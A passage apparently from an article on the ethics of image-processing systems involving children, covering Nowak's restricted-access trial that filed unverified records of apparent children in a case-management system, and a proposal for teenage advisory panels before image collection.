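Restricting access limits misuse but also makes outside checks harder. Nowak would restrict his system to partnerships with child-protection organisations, with third-party audits, and he doesn't name the farm. He also admits that the trial fell short of his own principles, because the system filed records of apparent children in a live case-management system although nobody could verify their ages from the pictures. He considers this acceptable in a supervised trial but not at a larger scale.

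A panel of teenagers could tell researchers things that a review board might miss, such as which pictures embarrass them and who they fear might see a list. Schirmer and colleagues cite interviews with children aged 12 to 14 in which some said that their parents deliberately ignored their wishes about posting. The panel can't consent on behalf of thousands of other children, and it can't speak for toddlers with much authority. Researchers should consult it before collecting any images, while it can still persuade them to use a smaller sample or drop the study.
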